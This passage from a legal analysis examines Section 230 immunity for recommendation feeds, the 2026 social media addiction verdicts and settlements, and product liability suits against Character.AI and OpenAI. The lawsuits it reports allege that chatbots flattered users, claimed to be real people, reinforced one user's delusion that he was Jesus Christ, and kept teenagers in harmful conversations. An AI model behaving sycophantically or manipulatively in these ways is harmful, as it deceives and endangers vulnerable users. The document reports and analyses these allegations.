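Goldman is also persuasive about search. The Third Circuit distinguished a video that a user searched for from one that TikTok promoted without "any specific user input". But search engines also rank their results, and TikTok chose videos for Nylah partly based on what she had done in the app. Goldman asks whether following someone's account would count as a specific input. The court did not answer this question, although immunity for a system trained on user behaviour depends largely on the answer.

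In *Between a TikTok and a Hard Place*, an article for the blog Truth on the Market, Sperry (2024) relies on the text of the statute. Congress defined the protected services to include providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" and organise it. Sperry thinks it would make no sense for a company to lose protection by doing what the definition describes. TikTok made a version of this argument, and Matey replied that a definition confers no immunity by itself. But he accepted that a service does not become a content provider just by organising other people's material, a point that is hard to reconcile with the majority's reasoning.

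Sperry also warns that plaintiffs who overcome Section 230 by arguing that a recommendation is TikTok's own speech may give TikTok a First Amendment defence. In 1991, the Ninth Circuit rejected two readers' claims against the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia, partly to protect free speech. The readers had relied on the book and become critically ill. Sperry acknowledges that TikTok might still owe a duty of care if it had promised to protect users from harmful content.

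McBrien thinks that the Third Circuit reached the right result for questionable reasons. The claim was about TikTok's design of its algorithm, so a court could have found that the harm arose from the company's own conduct without calling the algorithm's output speech. Calling it speech may make it harder for legislatures to regulate systems that maximise engagement. McBrien's complaint that the judges ignored the limits of *Moody* is unfair, because they discussed the footnote about feeds that respond solely to users and relied on TikTok's concession that its algorithm was different. His main argument is still the most convincing of the objections, because it explains why TikTok should have to answer for its ranking without treating the ranking as an opinion.

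### Feeds that only mirror their users

*Moody* and *Anderson* together produce an odd result in a hypothetical case where two video apps both recommend a dangerous stunt to a child. The first app's staff have written guidelines and demote content they consider harmful, but they miss the stunt. The second app's staff have no content rules and train their ranking model only to maximise watch time.

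The first app's feed reflects its owner's judgements, so under *Anderson* the recommendation is the company's own speech and Section 230 does not apply. The second app's feed responds only to what users do, so its owner may have no First Amendment protection. But that owner can argue that the feed expresses no views and merely passes on other people's videos, and that Section 230 immunity therefore still applies. The company that tried to protect children could be sued, while the one that did not try could have the case dismissed. Congress passed Section 230 after the Prodigy case to prevent this kind of result.

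The argument for the second company has a gap, however, because the Third Circuit held that an expressive feed is the platform's own speech but left open whether an unexpressive feed is someone else's. A company can injure people through conduct that expresses nothing, and under McBrien's approach the decision to rank videos by watch time would be such conduct. The second company might then have neither Section 230 immunity nor a free speech defence.

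Much therefore depends on whether any trained system responds "solely" to its users. If "solely" covers everything that affects the ranking, hardly any system qualifies. TikTok's system used age and demographics, and X's engineers set the weights in its system.

The Supreme Court contrasted feeds that follow users' apparent wishes with feeds that apply "independent content standards". A rule against posts that glorify violence is such a standard. A decision to maximise watch time does not seem to be one, because it does not depend on what the platform thinks people should watch. Some choices fall in between. When Facebook reduced the weight of "angry" reactions to zero, it decided that anger should no longer help a post to spread, but it did not judge any particular post.

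On this second reading, a developer can be responsible for a ranking without expressing anything through it, because choosing an objective is a decision with foreseeable effects, like choosing how fast a machine runs.

Large platforms also remove some posts under their guidelines, so few of their feeds would reflect only user behaviour. Courts could address this by examining the part of the system that a lawsuit concerns. Barrett expected the analysis to vary "from function to function". If a plaintiff objects to the part designed to increase watch time, the spam filter in the same app should not matter much.

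Companies should have to give consistent accounts of their systems. Justice Thomas complained, in a remark the Third Circuit quoted, that platforms claim to be "fully responsible for their websites" when this brings constitutional protection but disclaim responsibility when it could bring liability. A company that has argued in one court that its feed embodies its editorial judgement is in a weak position to argue in another that users shaped the feed.

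### Rulings since *Anderson*

Most appellate judges who have considered the issue since have sided with the companies on Section 230. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the child of a man killed in the 2015 shooting at a Black church in Charleston sued over Facebook's part in radicalising the gunman. The Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal. It compared Facebook's ranking to newspaper editors' decisions about what to put on the front page, according to the New York Appellate Division, Fourth Department's *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025).

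*Patterson* arose from a similar crime, the racist murder of ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo in 2022. Survivors and relatives sued Meta, Alphabet, Reddit and other companies, alleging that their products had addicted the teenage gunman and fed him racist content to keep him engaged. In July 2025 a divided Appellate Division, a mid-level state court, dismissed the claims against the social media companies. The majority rejected *Anderson*, which it called the only appellate authority on the plaintiffs' side. It reasoned that if recommending a post made it the platform's own speech, every platform with a recommender system would be liable for every defamatory post it recommended, as Prodigy was.

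They added that the companies would win even if *Anderson* were right, because the First Amendment would then protect the recommendations. They called this a "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" proposition in the companies' favour. To reach this conclusion, they held that the footnote in *Moody* did not apply, because the plaintiffs accused the companies of choosing material to maximise the gunman's engagement, so the feeds were not responding "solely" to him. This reasoning is hard to accept, because someone chooses an objective for every algorithm. If choosing engagement were enough to make a feed expressive, the footnote would not apply to any feed.

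The dissenting judges thought the case was about features such as autoplay, endless scrolling and notifications at night, which a company could change without reviewing anyone's posts. They compared these to the filter in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), which showed how fast Snapchat users were travelling and allegedly encouraged them to drive recklessly. The Ninth Circuit had allowed a claim over the filter because it did not depend on what anyone posted. The majority answered that the Buffalo gunman would not have murdered anyone if he had been addicted to "cooking tutorials or cat videos". That is a good answer for that crime, but it would not work against a user who says that compulsive use itself made them ill, since cat videos could have kept them awake just as long. TechFreedom's *Section 230 Protects Platforms from Liability for Recommendation Algorithms* sides with the companies even in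 that situation, arguing that autoplay and endless scrolling are ways of displaying posts and that engaging presentation is part of publishing.

New York's highest court upheld the dismissal by four votes to three on 23 November 2026 (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*). It ruled for Meta, Alphabet and Reddit without relying on Section 230, holding that the gunman's actions were too extraordinary to be a foreseeable result of how those companies designed their platforms. It applied Section 230 to Discord, Twitch, Amazon and 4chan because the complaints had not specified what was addictive about their services.

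Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, stresses that the ruling settles little. The majority ruled against the gunman's victims, but limited its ruling to cases in which a product allegedly harmed a user who then harmed other people. Judge Halligan, who gave the majority its fourth vote, agreed with the dissenters that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that the companies wrongfully designed addictive products. She had "little doubt" that someone could allege a sufficient link between a platform's design and young users' mental health. She also thought the "traditional editorial functions" test left it largely unclear whether the test covers what modern platforms do. A user whom a product injured directly might therefore still win in New York.

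In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 gives Meta a defence against liability but not immunity from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. This procedural change may matter more to companies than the points above, because a company that fails to get a case dismissed under Section 230 can't appeal immediately and may have to go through a trial first. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* that the ruling let about 2,400 lawsuits over social media addiction proceed without deciding how far Section 230 reaches. Juries had returned verdicts in such cases earlier that year.

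Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech to Fight*, objects that the ruling affects small services as well as large ones. A small forum may be unable to afford a trial even if it would win on appeal. But plaintiffs can usually demand internal documents once a case continues past the first motion, and without those documents, people outside a company may never learn what its system was trained to maximise.

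Judges are also beginning to address the question that *Moody* left open. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose refused to suspend a California law that restricts children's access to "addictive feeds" without a parent's consent. Masnick (2026), in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, summarises the ruling as protecting decisions to block speech but not decisions to recommend it. Masnick, who writes for Techdirt, considers the ruling terrible, and it is only preliminary. But if higher courts agree, states will have much more freedom to regulate personalised feeds.

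Courts have so far influenced immunity for recommendations more than Congress has. Masnick's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) contrasts years of talk in Congress about reforming or repealing Section 230 with what he sees as judges' steady weakening of it. The courts' rulings differ by region, so a recommendation that could lead to a trial in Pennsylvania may have complete immunity in Virginia, which is in the Fourth Circuit.

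### Text that a chatbot writes

All these cases concern posts made by someone other than the platform. TikTok ranked the Blackout Challenge video, but a user filmed it. No third party wrote GPT-4o's reply that a soggy cereal cafe had potential. *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), by the law firm Willkie, predicted that generative AI might "further blur the line" between a platform's content and other people's. A developer could try to exploit this in several ways.

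A chatbot company seeking immunity could say that its model learned to write from other people's text, or that the user's prompt produced the reply. It could point out that the services Congress had in mind include those that "digest" or "translate" content, which is roughly what a chatbot does when it summarises a web page. It could even argue that users helped create a flattering reply by pressing thumbs-up on thousands of earlier ones.

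The words "in whole or in part" are a serious obstacle to all of these arguments. A reply can have more than one content provider, and a company responsible for even part of its creation cannot call it entirely someone else's. The argument from thumbs-ups has a further weakness, because users provided ratings, but a person injured by bad advice is suing over the advice, which came from a model the company trained and released.

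Section 230 could protect a developer in some cases. If a chatbot accurately quotes a defamatory article, the quoted words come from someone else, and the developer resembles a search engine. If the chatbot selects the article and urges the user to believe it, the recommendation raises the same dispute as TikTok's feed, but the urging is text the chatbot wrote itself. Most of what a sycophantic chatbot says has no other author, so the developer would probably have to rely on different defences, such as free speech or a lack of proof that the chatbot caused the harm.

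## Design liability in the social media trials

Section 230 protects companies from liability for what their users post, so young people who say social media made them ill are suing over how the companies designed their apps. They blame infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications, beauty filters and recommendation algorithms. Their lawyers argue that the companies chose these features and are at fault for them regardless of which posts a user saw. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury became the first to accept this argument, in *K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube*.

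### A jury finds two companies negligent

K.G.M., whose lawyers called her Kaley in court, was 20 at the time of the trial. She began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine or eleven (reports differ), although Instagram's minimum age is 13. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) describes her testimony that she ran to the school bathroom to check the "likes" on her posts, withdrew from friends and family, and developed depression and body dysmorphia. She also sued TikTok and Snap, but both settled before the trial, leaving Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, as the defendants.

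According to Huamani and Ortutay, in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*, the jury reached these conclusions about each company:

- It was negligent in designing or operating its platform.
- Its negligence was a substantial factor in harming Kaley.
- It knew that the platform was dangerous, or likely to be dangerous, when a minor used it.
- It failed to give an adequate warning, which added to the harm.
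- It acted with malice, oppression or fraud, which allowed the jury to consider punitive damages.

At least nine of the 12 jurors had to agree on each point. The jury deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days, and two jurors consistently disagreed with the rest about liability. On 25 March the jury awarded $3 million in compensatory damages, with Meta to pay 70% and Google 30%, and another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's total share was $4.2 million, about eleven minutes of its 2025 revenue, which was $201 billion according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*.

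The jury's findings concern negligence, although Michigan Public describes the verdict as treating social media apps as defective products. Under strict product liability, Kaley could have won without proving that anyone was careless. Her lawyers instead had to persuade jurors that the companies behaved badly, so the companies' internal documents about their aims became central evidence.

### Engagement targets as evidence

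Kaley's lawyers showed the jury Meta documents about attracting and keeping young users. One included the statement that to "win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens". According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to rival apps. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded by asking why people would "keep using the product" if they weren't having a good experience. This defence relies on revealed preference, and it is weakest for children who say they can't stop using the product.

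After the verdict, the companies asked the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to overturn it or order a new trial. She refused on 9 June. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* reports that she found substantial evidence that Meta's design features harmed Kaley "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared". She also found substantial evidence that YouTube used features that would "maximize engagement to the point of creating addiction".

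Kuhl's wording comes close to treating the pursuit of engagement as conduct a company can be liable for. But she was describing features that carried out that objective, and she assessed each platform's "design architecture" as a whole. According to the law firm Hollingsworth LLP, Kaley's lawyers had challenged algorithmic amplification of content as well as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. How much the algorithm contributed is not clear from the jury's reported findings or the passages MediaPost quotes. If an appeal court decided that Section 230 protects the algorithm but not autoplay, it would struggle to tell whether the jury would have reached the same verdict on autoplay alone.

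A parallel federal case, in which 29 states sued Meta, produced a fuller public record of what the company's staff were trying to increase. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites an email in which Meta's finance chief asked for updates on goals for teenagers, including a target of millions of teen users. One employee worried that "driving sessions" of use gave the company an incentive to make its product more addictive. Another complained of "top down directives" aimed at "making sure people keep coming back for more". A product strategy document noted that teenagers are sensitive to the pleasant effects of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's response to rewards, and added, "This presents opportunities for us."

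The states accused Meta of deceiving the public, partly by denying that it designed its products to be addictive. In 2021, for example, a senator asked Meta's head of safety whether the business model was to keep more eyeballs on its services for longer, and she replied that this was "not actually how we build our products". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that a jury could find the denials false if the states' evidence showed that Meta had designed its platforms to cause compulsive use. She ruled that jurors could also use emails sent to executives as evidence of what those executives knew, and the dopamine document as evidence of intent.

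The states also claimed that Meta's design was itself an unfair business practice. Because of Section 230, Gonzalez Rogers had earlier restricted this claim to appearance-altering filters, tools for limiting time on the platform, and Instagram's multiple accounts. Her list left out recommendation algorithms, autoplay and infinite scroll. The states could use Meta's engagement goals to show that it had been dishonest, but they could not base the unfairness claim on the ranking system used to pursue those goals.

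The documents are less conclusive than they sound, because a judge at this stage must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the side resisting the motion, and an employee who calls Instagram a drug is giving an opinion. Zuckerberg's deposition is harder to dismiss. He agreed under oath that Meta knew "problematic use" was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users. A company that knows this and still sets goals for usage has decided the risk is acceptable, even if nobody there wanted any child to become addicted.

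### New Mexico's case

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million under a different legal theory, finding that the company had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued under a consumer protection law, the Unfair Practices Act. His investigators had posed as children on Meta's platforms and recorded the sexual solicitations they received and how Meta responded. Jurors counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026).

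These penalties do not compensate an injured person, so Torrez, unlike Kaley's lawyers, did not have to show that Instagram had made a particular child ill. But a deception claim is also narrower, because a company could avoid it by being candid about its platform's dangers without changing what the platform maximises.

In a second phase, Judge Bryan Biedscheid considered without a jury whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as health. On 6 August he found that it had, and ordered the company to pay a further $567 million towards repairing the damage and to make changes for five years. Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections* (2026) lists monthly limits on teenagers' use, restrictions on notifications, tighter controls on adults who contact minors, and safeguards for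 AI chatbots. Meta said it would appeal.

Biedscheid did not order changes to autoplay, infinite scroll or recommendations. According to Pixel Envy's *Judge Orders Meta to Create $567M Abatement Fund for Child Harms*, he thought changing autoplay and infinite scroll risked violating the First Amendment and Section 230 because of their "direct effect" on "content presentation". He called the state's proposals for the recommendation algorithm "vague and aspirational". PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* reports another reason, which is that restricting only Meta's features would harm the company because competitors use the same ones.

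His reasoning is hard to reconcile with Kuhl's, since she upheld damages for features that he regarded as ways of presenting content. But the two judges were considering different remedies. Damages make a company pay for past harm and let it decide what to change, whereas Torrez was asking a judge to dictate how a feed should work in future, and a judge can reasonably be more cautious about that. The complaint about vagueness is also fair. To order a change to a recommendation algorithm, a court needs a specific alternative, such as a lower weight on predicted watch time, and a plaintiff can hardly propose one without knowing the current objective.

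The point about competitors is weaker as a reason for keeping harmful features, because every company in the industry could make it. Biedscheid left such changes to the other branches of government, which can bind all the companies.

### Whether design can be separated from content

Masnick thinks these lawsuits can't separate a platform's design from its content. In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta Should Understand What* (2026), he imagines an Instagram on which every post is a video of paint drying. The app has the same infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and recommendations, but nobody becomes addicted or sues. He concludes that the features do harm only through the content they deliver, so a lawsuit over the features is a lawsuit over content. Goldman, whom he quotes, calls the line between design choices and publication decisions "illusory".

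Meta similarly argued after the trial that the evidence repeatedly tied Kaley's problems to the content she viewed and not to features such as autoplay (NY Daily Record, 2026). The court had told jurors to disregard that content, but witnesses could hardly describe her use of Instagram without mentioning it. Lawyers for Meta and Google objected many times during the trial that testimony was straying into content, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

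Opposing campaigners reply that the companies' own actions caused the harm. EPIC's *Jury Finds Meta and Google Negligent in Landmark Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) compares social media platforms to a charger that starts a fire or an airbag that fails to open. The comparison doesn't quite answer Masnick, because a charger can start a fire without anyone else's content.

A better reply is that the paint-drying example shows only that addiction requires interesting content, not that design makes no difference. The effect of design can be tested by keeping the posts the same and changing the feature, as a company does when it switches autoplay off for some users in an A/B test. If those users watch for an hour less, autoplay accounts for the difference, even though it wouldn't have kept anyone watching paint dry.

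This reply works well for autoplay, notifications and infinite scroll, but less well for recommendation algorithms. Different algorithms show people different posts, so a comparison between them can't keep the content the same. A teenager who becomes ill after a feed shows her hundreds of videos about extreme dieting will find it difficult to state her complaint without mentioning dieting. But if compulsive use itself made her ill, as in the cat-video example from the Buffalo case, she can blame the company for training its system to maximise watch time, and the court doesn't have to judge any video. Lawyers who want to hold a company responsible for its objective therefore have a stronger case about compulsive use than about harmful material.

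Masnick also worries about small websites, which make design choices too. But Kaley's lawyers had to prove negligence, knowledge of the danger and a link to her injury, and those requirements would protect most small forums that could afford to fight a case to a verdict.

### The dispute over causation

The companies' other main defence was that social media had not caused Kaley's illness. Meta pointed to medical records that indicated emotional and physical abuse at home, and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. Under the law, jurors had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her illness, not whether it was the only cause or even the main one. They could believe both that Kaley had a painful childhood and that Instagram made things worse. A troubled home may make a child more vulnerable to an app that offers constant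 approval, but it also makes it difficult to say how she would have fared without the app.

Google relied on its own data, which showed that Kaley had spent an average of about one minute a day on YouTube Shorts, the section of short videos with infinite scroll. That is good evidence against blaming YouTube's infinite scroll, but it doesn't refute the whole claim, because Shorts launched in 2020, when Kaley was about 14, and she had been using YouTube since she was six.

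The dispute about one person rests on a scientific dispute about social media addiction. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) adds in the rest of its title that experts keep calling this premise wrong. In the states' case, Meta argued that "social media addiction" is not an accepted diagnosis, because neither the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual nor the International Classification of Diseases lists it. Gonzalez Rogers did not think this settled the matter. The manual dates from 2013, and the association has since published a definition of the term. The states' experts were also prepared to testify that Meta's features encourage use resembling clinical dependency, so she left the existence and extent of such addiction for a jury to decide.

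Meta's research supports part of the states' case. A 2023 presentation reported that 56% of the teenage Instagram users surveyed said it was difficult to manage their time on social media. Those who said it interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete Instagram. The second finding helps Meta a little, because a company that loses compulsive users has a commercial reason to reduce compulsive use. But a team that has to meet a quarterly target for sessions may not notice that some users will leave the following year.

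A survey of this kind can't show that Instagram's design caused the difficulty, because teenagers who struggle with self-control may both use the app more and report more problems. A/B tests can show whether a feature increases use, but not whether the extra use makes people depressed, unless the company also measures users' health. In a claim like Kaley's, the link between use and illness is therefore more doubtful than the link between design and use.

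### Settlements and the appeal

No other personal injury case of this kind reached a verdict in the seven months after Kaley's. A 15-year-old boy from Florida was due to go to trial in Los Angeles on 27 July. He settled with YouTube, TikTok and Snap, then dropped his claims against Meta, which paid him nothing (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*). His lawyers mentioned the overall success of the litigation and his worries about a gruelling, weeks-long trial. The first school district chosen for a trial settled with all the companies.

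A second Los Angeles trial began in late October with two teenage girls, S.J. and K.D.B., as plaintiffs. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that both had already settled with TikTok and YouTube. Meta settled with S.J. days before the trial and with K.D.B. two days after jury selection started. Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial testing claims social media caused* (2026).

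The largest settlement was with the states, whose trial against Meta began on 18 August and ended in its second week, when the company agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) adds that Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. Meta admitted nothing, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

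OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety* (2026) reports that the settlement gives users under 18 a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6am, which only a parent can lift. Meta must also hide like counts on minors' posts, offer young users a feed that is not personalised by an algorithm, and give an independent auditor "expansive access to information and resources".

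None of these terms changes what the ranking system maximises for a teenager who keeps the personalised feed. The time limit weakens the incentive behind that objective, because the teenager isn't allowed to stay for a third hour. The auditor may matter more in the long run, because an outsider with access to Meta's records could find out what its systems are trained to increase. Until now, finding that out has mostly taken a lawsuit.

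Meta filed a notice of appeal in Kaley's case on 7 July, and Google said it would appeal too. The companies will argue again that Section 230 and the First Amendment bar the claims. If the appeal court agrees, Kaley will lose even if the jury got every fact right. If it upholds the verdict, trial courts in California will have to let similar claims go before juries, but those juries could still find that a different company was careful or that a different plaintiff's illness had other causes.

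Until then, the verdict binds only the parties. Kuhl's refusal to overturn it means the evidence was sufficient to support the jury's finding. Another jury could have heard the same witnesses and sided with the two dissenters. The verdict's clearest effect has been on bargaining. Lawyers for the thousands of people with pending claims can now point out that, after reading a company's plans for keeping children on its app, ten of 12 jurors thought the company should pay.

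## Product liability for chatbots

Kaley's jury had to decide whether Meta and Google had been careless. Many people suing chatbot companies also claim strict liability, which does not depend on carelessness. For that claim, they have to show that the chatbot's design was defective, and courts have two ways of deciding whether it was.

### Two tests for a defective design

In California, plaintiffs can use either of two tests to show that a design is defective, under the state supreme court's ruling in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, it is defective if its dangers outweigh its advantages. Jurors consider how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have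 cost and what drawbacks it would have had. Once a plaintiff in California shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits were worth the risk. In many other states, the plaintiff has to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, rely on the consumer expectations test in their suit against OpenAI, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The test is attractive in a case about sycophancy because users may not recognise flattery. Cheng and colleagues' participants described flattering chatbots as "objective" and "fair", so they evidently expected candour and thought they were getting it.

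The California Supreme Court held in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) that the consumer expectations test works only where jurors know from everyday experience what to expect. Jurors can judge without an expert whether a chatbot should assure a man that he is Jesus Christ, but most harmful flattery is milder, and they have no everyday sense of how often a chatbot should agree with a mistaken user. The test also becomes less useful as a danger becomes better known, because if everyone comes to expect chatbots to flatter them, a chatbot that does so meets consumers' expectations.

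### What the safer design would be

A lower weight on user ratings is the most natural alternative design, because it leaves the product largely the same. Meta's experiment shows what the evidence might look like, since the main disadvantage of the version with no weight on hearts was that it earned fewer of them. A company defending the higher weight would have to argue that users' enjoyment is a benefit in itself, which is true but a weak defence to a claim over a serious illness.

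A lower weight, however, reduces flattery without eliminating it. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often give higher scores to agreement even when trained on ordinary preference data. A developer could therefore argue that this particular user would have heard the same flattery even with a lower weight.

A developer could plainly train a chatbot without user ratings, since OpenAI apparently did not use thumbs-up ratings for years. But the developer would lose information about what people find useful, and paid annotators also prefer responses that agree with them. A plaintiff gains little by proposing to remove user ratings entirely if giving them less weight would have prevented the injury.

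A sycophancy test that can block a release is part of the company's procedure, not a property of the chatbot. It therefore fits most naturally in a negligence claim, where jurors ask what a careful company would have done. In a strict liability claim, the test matters only for which model users would have had instead. If a test had blocked OpenAI's April 2025 update, users would have kept the late-March version, which also flattered them. A test can also miss the people most at risk, as Williams and colleagues' benchmarks did when only 2% of simulated users were vulnerable.

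In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raine family's lawyers point out that ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text, and argue that OpenAI could also have made it stop conversations about self-harm. This is easier to prove than a claim about the model's weights, because OpenAI already had the technology and the lawyers don't need access to its training records. But even a reliable stop would leave the training objective unchanged, so the chatbot could go on flattering users who never triggered it.

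A product can also be defective because it lacks a warning. In California, a manufacturer must warn of risks that were known or knowable from the best scientific knowledge available at the time. By 2025 those risks included sycophancy. The plaintiff must also show that a warning would have made a difference, but in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, knowing that advice came from an AI did not reduce its effect on people's judgement of a conflict. A user experiencing a delusion is also unlikely to heed small print. A warning is more likely to help a parent decide whether a child should have the app.

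### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The first important ruling on these questions came from Florida. Sewell Setzer, who was 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with chatbots on Character.AI, most of them imitating characters from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had supplied computing services and later licensed the technology. She alleged that Sewell had become addicted, that the chatbots imitated human mannerisms and insisted they were real people, and that the company used his data to keep his attention and so collect more data for its models. The last allegation is the closest to a complaint about training on user signals.

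The defendants argued mainly that the First Amendment barred the whole case and that Character.AI was a service, not a product. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the others continue. She took Garcia's allegations as true in the order (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, 2025), so she did not decide whether the chatbot harmed Sewell.

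Conway started from older cases about books and video games, in which courts generally refused to treat ideas or words as products. She treated Character.AI as a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Her examples of design choices were the failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of a way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and the programming of characters to use human mannerisms.

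Sycophancy is hard to place on either side of that line. Flattery exists only in the words a chatbot produces, whereas an age check can be missing even if nobody talks to the chatbot. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes the ruling as covering harm from "reinforcement loops", which goes further than Conway's examples. There is still a good argument for treating sycophancy as design. A sycophantic model agrees with whatever the user already believes, so a developer can reduce that tendency without suppressing any opinion, and can measure it without deciding which opinions are acceptable.

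Conway was more tentative about free speech. She accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared the output to video games and social media without explaining why words that a language model strings together express anything. She drew on Justice Barrett's doubts in *Moody* about systems that make choices no human being has made.

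The free speech group FIRE's case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls this analysis "cursory". The criticism is partly fair, because a reader can learn from a sentence or take comfort in it whoever or whatever wrote it. The company's motion, quoted by the think tank AEI, also relied on a long line of cases in which courts dismissed claims over speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide or homicide. But even if a higher court decided that chatbots' replies are speech, the First Amendment would not necessarily protect a company's failure to check users' ages.

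The ruling's discussion of duty is the part most useful to later plaintiffs. Florida law imposes a duty of care on anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk that they can control. Conway held that Garcia had adequately alleged such a duty, because the defendants released the app to the public even though, according to Garcia, they knew its dangers. On this reasoning, a company can owe a duty of care without having foreseen a particular conversation.

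Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the case, along with other families' suits, before any jury or appeal court had considered it (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides linked*). The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or ask to reopen it (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). Conway's order remains a trial judge's preliminary view, which other judges may follow or ignore. Goldman had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like this might give plaintiffs false hope.

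### The suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to deepen users' dependence and prolong their sessions. Their amended complaint describes language that imitated empathy and a memory feature that stored personal details. It also alleges that OpenAI had ample warning. By March 2025 Adam was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, and the company's systems flagged 377 messages in his conversations for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence.

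OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. In a court filing reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), it said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. Both sides could be right about the facts, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still make matters worse in between.

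One of the family's allegations concerns a rule that OpenAI wrote rather than an emergent trait. TIME reports that OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required the chatbot to refuse conversations about self-harm, whereas those of May 2024 said that it "should not change or quit the conversation", though it must not encourage self-harm. The family's lawyer calls this an intentional decision to "prioritize engagement". OpenAI may have had a kinder reason, since a flat refusal can leave a desperate person with nobody to talk to. Either way, the company cannot attribute that part of the chatbot's behaviour to its users' ratings.

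More suits followed in November 2025. In one, the parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o (McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025)). In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco combined 12 cases for joint handling, including Raine's and Shamblin's. The plaintiffs' petition, which accompanies his order in Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists the features they blame: persistent memory, human-like mannerisms, "heightened sycophancy", constant availability and an insistence on keeping conversations going. The list describes the chatbot's behaviour but does not mention thumbs-up ratings or any other reward signal.

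OpenAI supported coordinating the cases, and the Raine family opposed it. Murphy's order paused the cases until a judge was assigned to all of them, and did not decide duty, defect or causation. According to a law firm's summary of such cases on Mondaq, courts have yet to adopt any general theory of duty or defect for chatbots. It is also uncertain whether ChatGPT counts as a product in California. Conway's order cites a 2023 decision in which a California trial judge thought Facebook was more like a service, and SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes the state's courts as still "at a crossroads" over social media features.

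Several later complaints come from Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that also helped bring Garcia's case. Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder, survived a suicide attempt in March 2025. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), he alleges that GPT-4o encouraged his belief that he was Jesus Christ and described his doubts as "part of the journey". His lawyers add that in October 2025, after an update, the chatbot told him it could not "impersonate a divine being". They argue this proves that OpenAI could have built a safer version earlier. California courts admit later improvements as evidence in strict liability cases but not as evidence of negligence, so the update may support only his strict liability claim.

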